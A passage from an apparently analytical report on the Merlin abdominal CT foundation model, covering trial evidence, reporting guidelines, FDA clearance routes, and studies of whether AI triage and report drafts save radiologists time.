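A large Danish trial shows how hard it is to prove a benefit. Researchers randomised more than 46,000 men aged 65 to 74 and invited about 16,700 of them to tests that included a CT scan for calcium in the heart's arteries and for aneurysms. About 63% of those invited attended. After a median of just over five years, the trial had not clearly shown that the invitation reduced deaths, according to AuntMinnie's *Cardiac screening including CT may not reduce mortality*. An alert on an existing scan would cost less than an invitation to a new one, but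 researchers would still have to show that earlier detection saves lives.

### Five-year disease risk

A radiologist can check an aneurysm alert immediately, but a five-year prediction takes five years to check. The developers would therefore have to test such predictions on past patients or wait to see what happens to new ones.

Probabilities estimated from past patients' records can be misleading. Stanford's data exclude undiagnosed patients whose records end before five years, but include everyone diagnosed within that time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients develop diabetes within five years, and half of the other 900 leave the hospital system during that time. The dataset would then contain 100 patients with diabetes and 450 without, so the risk would appear to be 18% instead of 10%. This affects the ranking of patients by risk less than it affects the probabilities, which doctors need when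 they decide whom to treat. A better analysis would use survival methods, which include patients who left for as long as the hospital followed them.

Even a well-calibrated score is useful only if acting on it helps. Huck, Blair and colleagues (2026), in *AI Detection of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium to Enhance Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, tested this with a different tool, FDA-cleared to detect calcium in the heart's arteries on chest CT. They randomised 660 patients with some calcium, and for about half, clinicians received an email and an alert in the electronic record.

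| After 12 months | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 325 | 335 |
| Started or intensified cholesterol treatment | 62.7% | 19.1% |
| Average change in LDL ("bad") cholesterol | −17 mg/dL | −4 mg/dL |
| Strokes | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths from any cause | 9 | 2 |

This is strong evidence that alerts change treatment, but not that they help patients live longer. The researchers found no increase in follow-up heart tests. There were more deaths in the alert group (p = 0.035), but only five of the 11 deaths were cardiovascular. With so few deaths and so many outcomes compared, chance is a plausible explanation, though the researchers should keep monitoring deaths. The results come from a conference poster about a single-centre study, which the software's maker helped fund. The full trial aims for 1,500 participants, according to DecenTrialz, which republishes the trial's registry entry.

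That is still too few to measure most health benefits. Researchers would need about 6,700 patients in each group to detect a fall in heart attacks from 5% to 4% with 80% power. A trial of Merlin's risk scores would need a similar number.

### Draft reports

The developers can't set a single threshold for a report draft, which can be wrong in hundreds of ways. They would have to measure both omissions and false findings in the drafts.

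One of Blankemeier and colleagues' annotated examples contains both kinds of error. The draft describes a left kidney cyst that the radiologist did not report, but another section lists no kidney lesions. It mentions mild diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel), although the radiologist described the bowel as normal. It also leaves out a thickened bladder wall. The draft is 274 words long and the radiologist's report is 154, so there is more to check.

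The draft gives a series and image number for the cyst. Merlin receives a single resampled block of the scan, without those numbers, so the language model must have made up the reference in imitation of real reports. A radiologist in a hurry might take the reference as a sign that the finding is real.

To test the drafts, radiologists could first read each scan without seeing the draft and list every finding that should affect care. The researchers would then count serious omissions and serious made-up findings separately. They should also compare the final signed reports of radiologists who started from a draft with those of radiologists who didn't, because the errors that reach the patient's doctor matter most.

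Showing that dangerous errors are rare requires a large sample. If researchers check 300 drafts and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000 drafts and find none.

### What researchers are expected to report

Several guidelines list what authors should disclose at each stage. Collins and colleagues explain which guideline fits each kind of study. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant to the aneurysm test.

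| Guideline | Kind of study | What authors should report, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Accuracy of a diagnostic test | Intended use and user, reference standard, how they chose the threshold, whether the patients resemble those in practice, checks for bias |
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a model that estimates risk | 27 items, including the data, the outcome, the method and the model's performance |
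| DECIDE-AI | Early use in live care | Safety, errors, and how staff use the tool |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | Software version, how staff obtain the inputs and use the outputs, analysis of errors |

CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 version of CONSORT, the general standard for reporting randomised trials. Authors should now also consult the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a 30-item update of that standard.

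These standards cover reporting, so a study can meet all of them and still show that a tool is useless. A checklist doesn't guarantee full disclosure either. One completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has blank entries for sample size, bias assessment and study registration.

### Is anyone testing Merlin this way?

No prospective study of Merlin appears to have been registered as of early December 2026. News coverage and web searches turned up none, although a registry entry that doesn't name the model would be easy to miss. NIH mentioned no such study in its announcement.

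A registry entry would not be enough evidence for clinical use. For example, Veeva's *rapid abdominal diagnosis with ai radiology* lists a project with an estimated two million patients, but it divides them into training, validation and test sets to develop and test a model, rather than running a trial of the model's effect on care.

However, Stanford is leading a randomised trial of another CT tool. Its registry entry (Syfrah, 2026) lists a target of 120,000 people at six US health systems and a planned start in May 2026. Researchers will use an FDA-cleared algorithm to find calcium in the heart's arteries on existing chest scans, then notify patients and their clinicians either immediately or after six months. The main outcome is whether patients start or intensify cholesterol treatment.

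## What regulatory steps remain?

The FDA had not authorised Merlin for use on patients when NIH announced the model in March 2026. Before a company can sell Merlin as a medical product in the United States, it has to choose a specific task for the model, test it on that task and get the FDA's permission. Companies have done this many times for simple tasks such as measuring the aorta, and some of Merlin's developers have helped to get two CT tools cleared. Nobody had obtained permission for a tool that drafts radiology reports by September 2026.

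The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices is the first place to check whether Merlin's status has changed. Its 4 September 2026 version has 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs. But the list could easily miss a product built on Merlin. The FDA compiles it by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that it isn't comprehensive. A company could also sell a Merlin-based tool under another name. In 2025, the FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, which would make such products easier to find.

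### When a research model becomes a medical device

In US law, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Stanford can post Merlin's weights for research without FDA review, as long as it doesn't promote them for diagnosing patients. A company that sold the same weights as a way to find aneurysms would be marketing a device. The law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images.

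A hospital can run Merlin on old scans for research, subject to its usual ethics and privacy rules. It can also run the model on new scans, as long as nobody treating the patients sees the results. Once radiologists start to rely on the output, the hospital is using an unauthorised tool for a medical purpose. It is less clear how far device law applies to a hospital that adapts software only for its own patients, so a hospital should get legal advice first. A hospital that supplied the tool to other hospitals would look much more like a manufacturer.

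The same code can be both research software and part of a cleared product. The FDA has cleared two CT tools in Comp2Comp, another open-source project from Stanford, but not the Comp2Comp platform itself (Rao, Jensen and colleagues, 2026, *Comp2Comp*). The company Bunkerhill Health put the two tools through its own quality management system, without changing them, so that it could get them cleared and market them.

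### Three routes to the US market

By default, the law puts any type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 in class III, the highest of three risk classes. Class III devices need *premarket approval*, which usually requires the maker to provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Most developers of AI software avoid this route by getting their product into a lower class.

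The usual way to do so is *510(k) clearance*. The maker identifies a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. A new network design therefore doesn't rule out clearance by itself.

If no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can request *De Novo* classification. The FDA then defines a new type of device and sets rules for it, known as special controls. The first device of that type becomes a predicate for later ones, which spares competitors much of the regulatory work.

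The Federal Register order *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) describes an example of De Novo classification. Caption Health requested it on 28 September 2022 for software that measures how well the heart pumps, and the FDA granted the request 149 days later. The FDA didn't add the new device type to its regulations until June 2026, but other companies could use the product as a predicate before then.

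According to IntuitionLabs, 96.7% of the AI devices authorised up to 2023 came through 510(k), 2.9% through De Novo and 0.4% through premarket approval. In 2025, the median time from submission to clearance was 142 days, excluding the time needed to collect the evidence. Collecting the evidence for Merlin would probably take much longer than that.

Clearance often requires less evidence than a cautious hospital would want. IntuitionLabs cites a study of 691 cleared AI devices, which found that only six of the manufacturers' summaries mentioned a randomised trial and only three reported patients' health outcomes. Merlin could therefore reach the market for a simple task without proof that it helps patients live longer or recover faster.

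### The precedents for simpler tasks

The "prior precedent" in NIH's announcement probably refers to predicates. The two Comp2Comp tools are natural candidates, and the Merlin team knows them well, since Louis Blankemeier is a co-first author of the Comp2Comp paper and Akshay Chaudhari is a co-senior author.

The first tool, Abdominal Aortic Quantification (AAQ), outlines the abdominal aorta and reports its largest diameter. The FDA cleared it on 1 July 2025 for adults who have not had surgery on that artery. In the main test, Rao and colleagues compared its measurements with the average of three radiologists' measurements on 258 scans from four outside institutions. The average error was 1.58 mm (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 1.80 mm), within the 2.0 mm limit they had set beforehand.

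The researchers tested AAQ on 258 patients, far fewer than the roughly 7,000 consecutive patients that an aneurysm alarm would need. A smaller test was enough because AAQ has a narrower intended use. It provides a measurement, with no claim that it catches a certain share of aneurysms. The researchers therefore didn't need a natural mix of patients, and they deliberately included many with aneurysms (94 of the 258).

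The tool's error was above the overall average in some groups. It was 2.22 mm for patients with an aneurysm, for whom accuracy matters most, and 1.21 mm for the others. The error for aneurysm patients exceeded the 2.0 mm limit that applied to the whole group. On 15 scans with a tube voltage below 100 kilovolts, the error was 3.09 mm. Errors were also larger with contrast dye (1.89 mm) than without it (1.29 mm), although the dye usually makes arteries easier to see.

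The second tool, Bone Mineral Density (BMD), flags adults aged 30 or over whose CT scan suggests low bone density. The FDA cleared it on 8 April 2025. The researchers tested it on 371 patients from four outside institutions who had also had DXA, the standard X-ray test for bone density. BMD flagged 81.0% of the patients with low density and correctly left 78.4% of the others unflagged. That was good enough for a tool that does not replace DXA and only flags people who might otherwise never have been tested.

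The closest precedent for detecting emergencies is abdominal CT triage software from Aidoc, a radiology AI company. The software alerts staff to scans that may be urgent so that a radiologist can read them sooner. In January 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had cleared 11 new uses of the software, which also includes three uses cleared earlier. It runs on Aidoc's own foundation model, CARE, which shows that abdominal CT software built on a foundation model can be cleared.

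Aidoc's results would be hard for Merlin to match. IntuitionLabs reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% for the 11 new uses. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.997 if the scores for cases with and without the finding follow bell curves of equal width. Merlin's mean zero-shot AUROC for 30 findings at the University of Pennsylvania was 0.656. The findings and patients were different, but the gap is so large that a company would almost certainly have to fine-tune Merlin on labelled cases of each emergency.

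The FDA has also cleared a foundation-model tool for chest X-rays, DeepHealth's Chest XRay. It received 510(k) clearance in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The tool detects and locates suspected abnormalities, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. It is reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026).

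The table gives a rough estimate of how these precedents would apply to Merlin. The FDA has not ruled on any of these uses.

| Possible use of Merlin | Closest precedent | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the aorta | AAQ | 510(k) |
| Flagging low bone density | BMD | 510(k) |
| Alerting staff to urgent findings | Aidoc's abdominal CT triage | 510(k), one finding at a time |
| Predicting disease within five years | Risk software for a single disease, if its intended use is close enough | 510(k) or De Novo |
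| Drafting a report | No authorised tool as of September 2026 | Probably De Novo |
| Predicting hundreds of diagnosis codes | No obvious one | The maker would have to split it into separate uses |

A new device's intended use has to closely match its predicate's. A Merlin product that warned radiologists about aneurysms couldn't simply cite AAQ, because AAQ gives a diameter, which is a different intended use. The product would more likely need a triage or detection device as its predicate.

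Software that predicts disease years ahead is also starting to reach the FDA. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) included software that predicts breast cancer risk up to five years ahead from three-dimensional mammograms. This is similar in principle to Merlin's risk predictions, but the software covers one disease and uses one kind of scan, which doctors already use to look for that disease. Predicting diabetes from an abdominal CT scan is further from established practice.

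### Why one clearance would not cover the whole model

The FDA clears a product for stated uses. Merlin has one image encoder and hundreds of possible outputs, so its developers might reasonably want their earlier work to count when they add a new use. The FDA rejected a similar proposal in 2026.

Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology AI company, petitioned the FDA to partially exempt manufacturers from 510(k) if they already had a cleared device of the relevant kind, monitored their products after release, and trained their users. The proposal covered tools that help diagnose suspected cancers, tools that mark possible abnormalities, tools that do both, and triage tools. According to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review, the FDA received the petition in October 2025 and denied it in a letter of 1 April 2026. A Taiwanese news report, *美FDA最終令生效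 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026), says that a final order of 17 September confirmed the decision.

The FDA's reasons apply to Merlin. In the agency's view, success with one device doesn't show that a company can develop the next one well, because each use needs its own clinical expertise, patient data and method for deciding the correct answer. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency based this on a review of every device cleared under one product code over several years. It had put all of the applications on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the manufacturers already had an earlier device of the same general kind on the market.

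Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would notice if a software change made a product worse. The FDA disagreed, because a radiologist often doesn't know the true diagnosis when the software produces its result. In breast screening, for example, it may take a biopsy to show whether an alarm was right.

False alarms add up across outputs, which is another reason for separate reviews. Suppose each output has a specificity of 98% and errors are independent. The share of healthy patients with at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ for *n* outputs, which is 2% for one output, 20% for 11 and 45% for the 30 findings in Merlin's zero-shot test. With all 692 phenotype codes switched on, a healthy patient would trigger about 14 false alarms on average. Real errors overlap, so fewer patients would be affected, but outputs that each look accurate can still be unusable together.

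Testing all 692 codes with 139 positive cases each, as in the aneurysm example, would require about 96,000 positive cases in total. One patient can count towards several codes, but many of the diseases are rare, and radiologists or other specialists would have to confirm each diagnosis.

Zero-shot use is an even worse fit because users can type any phrase, and nobody can test every phrase in advance. A manufacturer would probably have to remove the text box, choose a fixed set of phrases for a few findings, and submit those. The clinical product would then lack most of the flexibility Merlin offers researchers.

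The manufacturer could still benefit from using one model for every use. It could keep the encoder fixed, train a small classifier for each use and seek clearance for a few uses at a time. The software, security checks and much of the paperwork would carry over from one submission to the next. Aidoc's product shows that several uses can share one foundation model and one clearance if the company has evidence for each use.

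### Updating a cleared model

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI, which developers often want to retrain. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer get certain changes authorised in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and how they could affect the device's benefits and risks.

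The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024. In 2025, 30 of 295 newly cleared AI devices had one, according to IntuitionLabs. When the FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition, it recommended these plans as a way to achieve some of the same aims.

Merlin's training data included no scans from Canon machines, for example. A company with a Merlin-based aorta tool could plan to retrain it on Canon scans and then test it on several hundred new ones. The plan might require an average error below 2 mm on Canon scans and on scans from every brand the tool already handled. If the new version passed, the company could release it without another 510(k). If it failed, hospitals would keep the old version. Such a plan generally can't cover a new intended use, such as detecting appendicitis instead of measuring the aorta.

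A Merlin-based measuring tool might fall into the same device type as Caption Health's device, and the special controls for that type show what the FDA expects. The test data must be independent of the training data and include enough cases from important patient groups and scanner types to estimate performance in each. The label must state that the device has a change plan, list past versions and explain how users will hear about new ones, according to the Federal Register.

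Merlin's shared encoder makes updates riskier, because retraining it for one disease can change how it handles others, as the Taiwanese group found with spinal fractures. A company that retrained the encoder to improve one cleared use would have to retest its other cleared uses. If it retrained only the small classifier for that use, the other outputs would not change.

Because Merlin's weights can be downloaded, a company can keep the tested version for as long as it likes, whereas another firm's online model may change without warning.

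### Draft reports

Report drafting is much further from clearance. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that, by September 2026, the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, would include Merlin's report writer.

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, seems to contradict that statement. The software helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, and its maker calls it the first cleared device with a large language model that patients talk to. A possible explanation is that the FDA doesn't consider the language model part of the medical function, since the patient's healthcare provider sets the insulin dosing. Either way, UpDoc would be a poor predicate for software that interprets scans.

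Three companies have received breakthrough designation for tools that draft radiology reports. This status gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority review, but does not allow it to sell the tool.

| Company | Announced | What the tool drafts | Status at the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognita | March 2026 | Chest X-ray reports | Investigational |
| Aidoc | June 2026 | Chest X-ray reports | Investigational |
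| Harrison.ai | November 2026 | Radiology reports, using earlier images and the patient's history | Investigational |

The designations can be narrower than the headlines suggest. Aidoc (2026) describes its tool, First Read, as a broad chest X-ray product, but a footnote says the designation covers four life-threatening findings.

Only 16% of designated devices have so far received marketing authorisation, according to Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting* (2026). Some of the rest are too recent to have received it. Aidoc's abdominal triage software received clearance about four months after its September 2025 designation, so the process can be quick when the evidence is ready and a predicate exists.

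Cognita has the closest links to Merlin. Its co-founders include Chaudhari and Blankemeier, who is its chief executive. It belongs to Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, the largest radiology practice in the United States. Mosaic says Cognita is developing tools for CT scans of every part of the body. AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners, Mosaic acquire Cognita Imaging* reports that an application built on Cognita's models already drafts results for X-rays and head CT scans, and that the models were in trials as part of the FDA process. Neither account mentions Merlin. The shared founders make it plausible that Cognita learned from the project, but they are not evidence that its products contain Merlin's weights.

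The FDA is also paying Cognita to study how to evaluate such tools. The 18-month, $1.29 million contract began on 22 June 2026, with Chaudhari as principal investigator and Blankemeier as co-investigator. Cognita will build a "jury" of several language models to grade reports written by people and by AI, and apply it to about a million examinations. It will send radiologists the cases in which the models' grades differ widely or the models detect important errors, according to Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M*.

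The project addresses the small size of studies in which radiologists check drafts. These studies usually cover a few hundred cases, but showing that the rate of dangerous errors is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 drafts with no such error. A reliable automated jury could check far more drafts, including reports on rare diseases and on scans from unusual scanners.

A jury of models helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three models each misjudge 10% of reports, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% of the time when they all misjudge the same reports. Language models are trained on similar text, so their mistakes probably overlap a good deal. If the jury treats the radiologist's report as correct, it also can't detect an abnormality that both the radiologist and the draft missed.

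Cognita also has a conflict of interest because it wants to sell the kind of product that its method would evaluate. The research can still be useful, but the FDA should have independent radiologists check the jury's grades before relying on them. The contract is for research and doesn't by itself bring Cognita's own products closer to clearance.

The FDA hasn't decided how it will review generative AI. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, suggests that a formal policy could be months or years away.

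The paper proposes judging risk by what the software does and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Software that only provides information would carry less risk than software that acts on its own. The FDA would then test the product somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on a set of standard cases and then on real patients' data or in supervised practice. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that these tests are essentially the ones device makers already do, with new names.

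The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. That could help report-drafting tools, whose rare errors are hard to find in a normal-sized trial. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

Merlin's report writer would probably need De Novo classification if its developers applied before the FDA had authorized a similar product. If Cognita, Aidoc or Harrison.ai gets authorization first, its product could become a predicate and make 510(k) possible for later tools. A chest X-ray product might still be too different from one that drafts abdominal CT reports to serve as its predicate. Merlin's drafts also often leave out abnormalities, which is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a predicate.

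### Who could apply

A company could apply instead of Stanford, because the MIT licence lets any company build a product on Merlin's weights. Bunkerhill's work on Comp2Comp shows how a company can take responsibility for software that a university developed. The applicant would become the manufacturer, with a legal duty to track complaints and fix faults. It would also need a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and changing the product.

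The company would also need scans from other hospitals, with radiologists' measurements or confirmed diagnoses, and permission to use them commercially. Stanford's scans would be a poor final test even if the company had a commercial licence for them, because Merlin was trained on most of them.

Describing Merlin's training could be harder for an outsider. The special controls for Caption Health's device type require a detailed account of the training data, including how the developers labelled it and which groups of patients it covers. The preprint provides some of this information, but the public dataset apparently lacks the diagnosis codes used to train Merlin, so a company would probably need Stanford's help.

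The August 2026 discussion paper suggests a way to provide it. The developer of a foundation model could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential *master file* on it, and device makers could refer to that file in their applications with the developer's permission. Stanford could then support several companies without becoming a manufacturer. The file wouldn't authorise Merlin for any use, and each company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). This is only a proposal, and it concerns generative devices, so it may never apply to a tool that only measures the aorta.

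A company also has to consider whether hospitals will pay. In mid-2024, the FDA's list had about 900 AI devices, but Medicare's administrators had assigned payment to only around 10, according to IntuitionLabs. An aorta tool built on Merlin would also compete with AAQ, whose code is free, so a company might see little reason to pay to get another aorta tool cleared.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

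FDA clearance doesn't permit sales in Europe. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation (a notified body) must assess it before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark and sell it. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for such software, including on data quality and human oversight. These were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028.

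In the United Kingdom, manufacturers must register their devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices under transitional rules that are set to run until June 2030 for products that meet the current EU regulation, so a company that obtained a CE mark for a Merlin-based tool could probably sell it in both the EU and Great Britain. The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada have agreed on five principles for change control plans. A company could therefore use much of the same plan in the UK, the US and Canada, although each regulator would make its own decision.

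## Would it make clinical assessments faster?

Nobody has published timings of radiologists using Merlin, so NIH's hope of faster assessments is untested. The best available evidence, from other tools, is mixed. AI drafts have usually saved time on CT reports, but only about a minute in one test on abdominal scans. Software that moves urgent scans up the queue helps those patients by making others wait longer. Automatic measurements have saved time at some hospitals but not others. Early prediction of disease would probably lead to more tests before it spared anyone a test.

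### Moving urgent scans up the queue

Radiologists could use Merlin's zero-shot findings, or a classifier fine-tuned for each emergency, to decide which scans to read first. Reading each scan would take as long as before.

Suppose ten scans are waiting, each takes 16 minutes to read, and the ninth shows a perforated bowel. If software moves that scan to the front, a radiologist gets to it 128 minutes sooner. The eight scans it overtook each wait 16 minutes longer, a total of 128 minutes, so the average wait doesn't change. The reordering is worthwhile if the alarm is right, but a false alarm would delay the reading of any real emergency among those eight scans.

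Much of the evidence on triage concerns blood clots in the lungs. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025), a study from the FDA and the University of Chicago, compared 4,694 scans from before a hospital installed Aidoc's triage software with 6,558 from afterwards. During working hours, the mean time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes, a saving of 22 minutes (95% confidence interval 6 to 39). At nights and weekends it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, which could easily be chance. New scans arrived every 2.2 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, so the software probably had more waiting scans to move urgent ones ahead of during the day.

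This was a simple before-and-after comparison, and the researchers discarded about a third of the original scans because the recorded report time came before the scan time. But the result is more believable because their queueing model, which used the hospital's workload, predicted savings of 30 and 2 minutes.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), a much larger study, found no overall gain in speed across 117,063 scans for suspected clots, read by 389 radiologists in one health system. The average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours while the number of scans rose by 16%. For patients who had a clot, the average time rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, even though the software put flagged scans first. These times include the wait between order and scan, so delays before the scan could have hidden faster reading.

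The number of these scans read per radiologist per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4, which the researchers see as a productivity gain. This is weak evidence of faster work, because if the total number of scans rose by only 16%, most of the increase must have come from fewer radiologists sharing them.

Merlin might help most with unsuspected emergencies on routine scans that would otherwise wait for days. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of unsuspected lung clots in which triage software cut the median report time from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes, but another study they cite found no significant change. Merlin would also have to detect the emergencies, and at the University of Pennsylvania it did little better than guessing on bowel obstruction.

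### Drafting the report

Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford AIMI and co-authored the Merlin preprint, expects AI-drafted reports to help radiologists more than detection and triage tools. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), he says that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which alarms are true. A draft, he says, "saves quite a bit of time and cognitive effort".

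The largest study of AI-drafted CT reports supports him. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes a conference presentation from Northwestern University on 52,230 scans, just over a third of them abdominal. Radiologists in ordinary practice could open an AI draft as a template and edit it. This saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, nearly a quarter of the reporting time, and radiologists added corrections to signed reports no more often than before.

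However, the radiologists chose when to use a draft, and they may have chosen the easier scans. The correction rate also includes only errors that somebody noticed.

Time savings varied widely in smaller tests. *Astra* is the most relevant because its developers trained the model partly on Merlin's dataset and timed six radiologists at a hospital whose data was not used in training. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) used drafts that GPT-4 wrote to imitate a report-writing model, with errors deliberately added to half of them.

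| Test | Minutes without a draft | Minutes with a draft |
|---|---|---|
| *Astra*, abdominal CT, junior radiologists | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| *Astra*, abdominal CT, mid-level radiologists | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| *Astra*, chest CT, junior radiologists | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| *Astra*, chest CT, mid-level radiologists | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Simulated drafts, three radiologists | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| NV-Reason-CT, times reported by the radiologists | 26.3 | 13.1 |

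The NV-Reason-CT result is the least reliable because the radiologists reported their own times and knew when they had AI help. Myronenko and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

*Astra* saved much less time on abdominal scans than on chest scans. Its abdominal drafts included small kidney cysts, bone lesions and hardened arteries that radiologists often miss, and the radiologists then had to check them. The drafts helped mostly by improving the finished abdominal reports, which scored about 11% higher for completeness and 9% higher for accuracy.

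X-ray studies suggest another reason to expect smaller time savings on abdominal CT. In a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays, described in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, AI cut reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds on X-rays where it found no abnormality, but did not change reading time on the others. Abdominal scans often show several minor abnormalities, so fewer of them offer that saving.

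AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation* reports that Cognita's drafting tool raised average efficiency by 18%. That figure needs more caution because it comes from the company's internal validation, and it concerns chest X-rays. Merlin would probably save less time than the better tools described here, because its drafts tend to leave out abnormalities.

### Relying too much on the draft

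A draft report saves the most time when the radiologist barely checks it, so faster reporting isn't necessarily better. In the chest X-ray study *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median reporting time for normal X-rays fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. That may be enough for an obviously normal X-ray, but it leaves little time to find something the draft missed.

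Wrong suggestions from an AI can make radiologists much less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Experience protected radiologists only partly, as the very experienced ones still fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment probably overstates the danger in practice, because a real product that was wrong on 30% of scans would soon lose its users' trust.

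Radiologists in the lung-clot study also accepted more of the software's alarms over time, rejecting 30% in the first year and 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether the radiologists had learned that the alarms were usually right or had stopped questioning them. A hospital could find out by asking a second radiologist to read a sample of flagged scans without seeing the alarms.

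Evidence also suggests that AI drafts reduce errors. Aidoc had independent specialists review more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which had started from its drafts. For CT, they found discrepancies in 2.4% of AI-assisted reports and 4.4% of the others, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). These are Aidoc's preliminary figures for its own product, but the difference is large.

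A study of abdominal and pelvic CT by another company, a2z Radiology AI, is harder to interpret. In *First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT* (Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists each read 50 scans, half of them with AI-drafted reports. They reported 86% of the acute findings that the other readers agreed on when they had a draft, compared with 63% without one, and found the work less mentally demanding. But some of the other readers had seen the same drafts, so if several radiologists copied the same mistake, it would have counted as agreement.

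In the test with planted errors, drafts didn't significantly change the number of clinically important errors in the final reports. But the test included only three radiologists, so it could have missed a sizeable effect.

### Measuring organs automatically

Merlin's segmentation software could outline the spleen or liver and report its volume, but nobody has tested whether that saves time. Radiologists judge most organs by eye and measure only a few things, so an automatic volume for every organ might give them more to check. Measuring tumours on follow-up scans takes longer, but the preprint's segmentation test covered organs and bones, not tumours.

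The closest evidence comes from software that finds and measures lung nodules. In a study of 39,323 scans at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, the median reporting time for chest CT was 21.3 minutes before such software and 18.2 minutes with it (Hall, 2026, *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*). Chest specialists became 25% faster, but general radiologists became only 2.6% faster. The researchers did not assess accuracy.

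*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied two Beijing hospitals that introduced AI software to analyse chest CT scans. It used 185,044 CT reports by radiologists who worked there both before and after the change, and compared the change in reporting time for chest scans with the change for other scans, which the software didn't analyse. At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, the software saved 1.4 minutes per report on average and 2.7 minutes by the second year. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, reports took 0.9 minutes longer, though that may be chance.

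The combined result, an increase of 0.86 minutes, is a poor summary of the hospitals' separate results. Three quarters of the AI-assisted reports came from Anzhen, where reporting got faster. The results for each hospital suggest that a trial of a few months could miss a benefit that takes two years to appear.

### Sparing a later test

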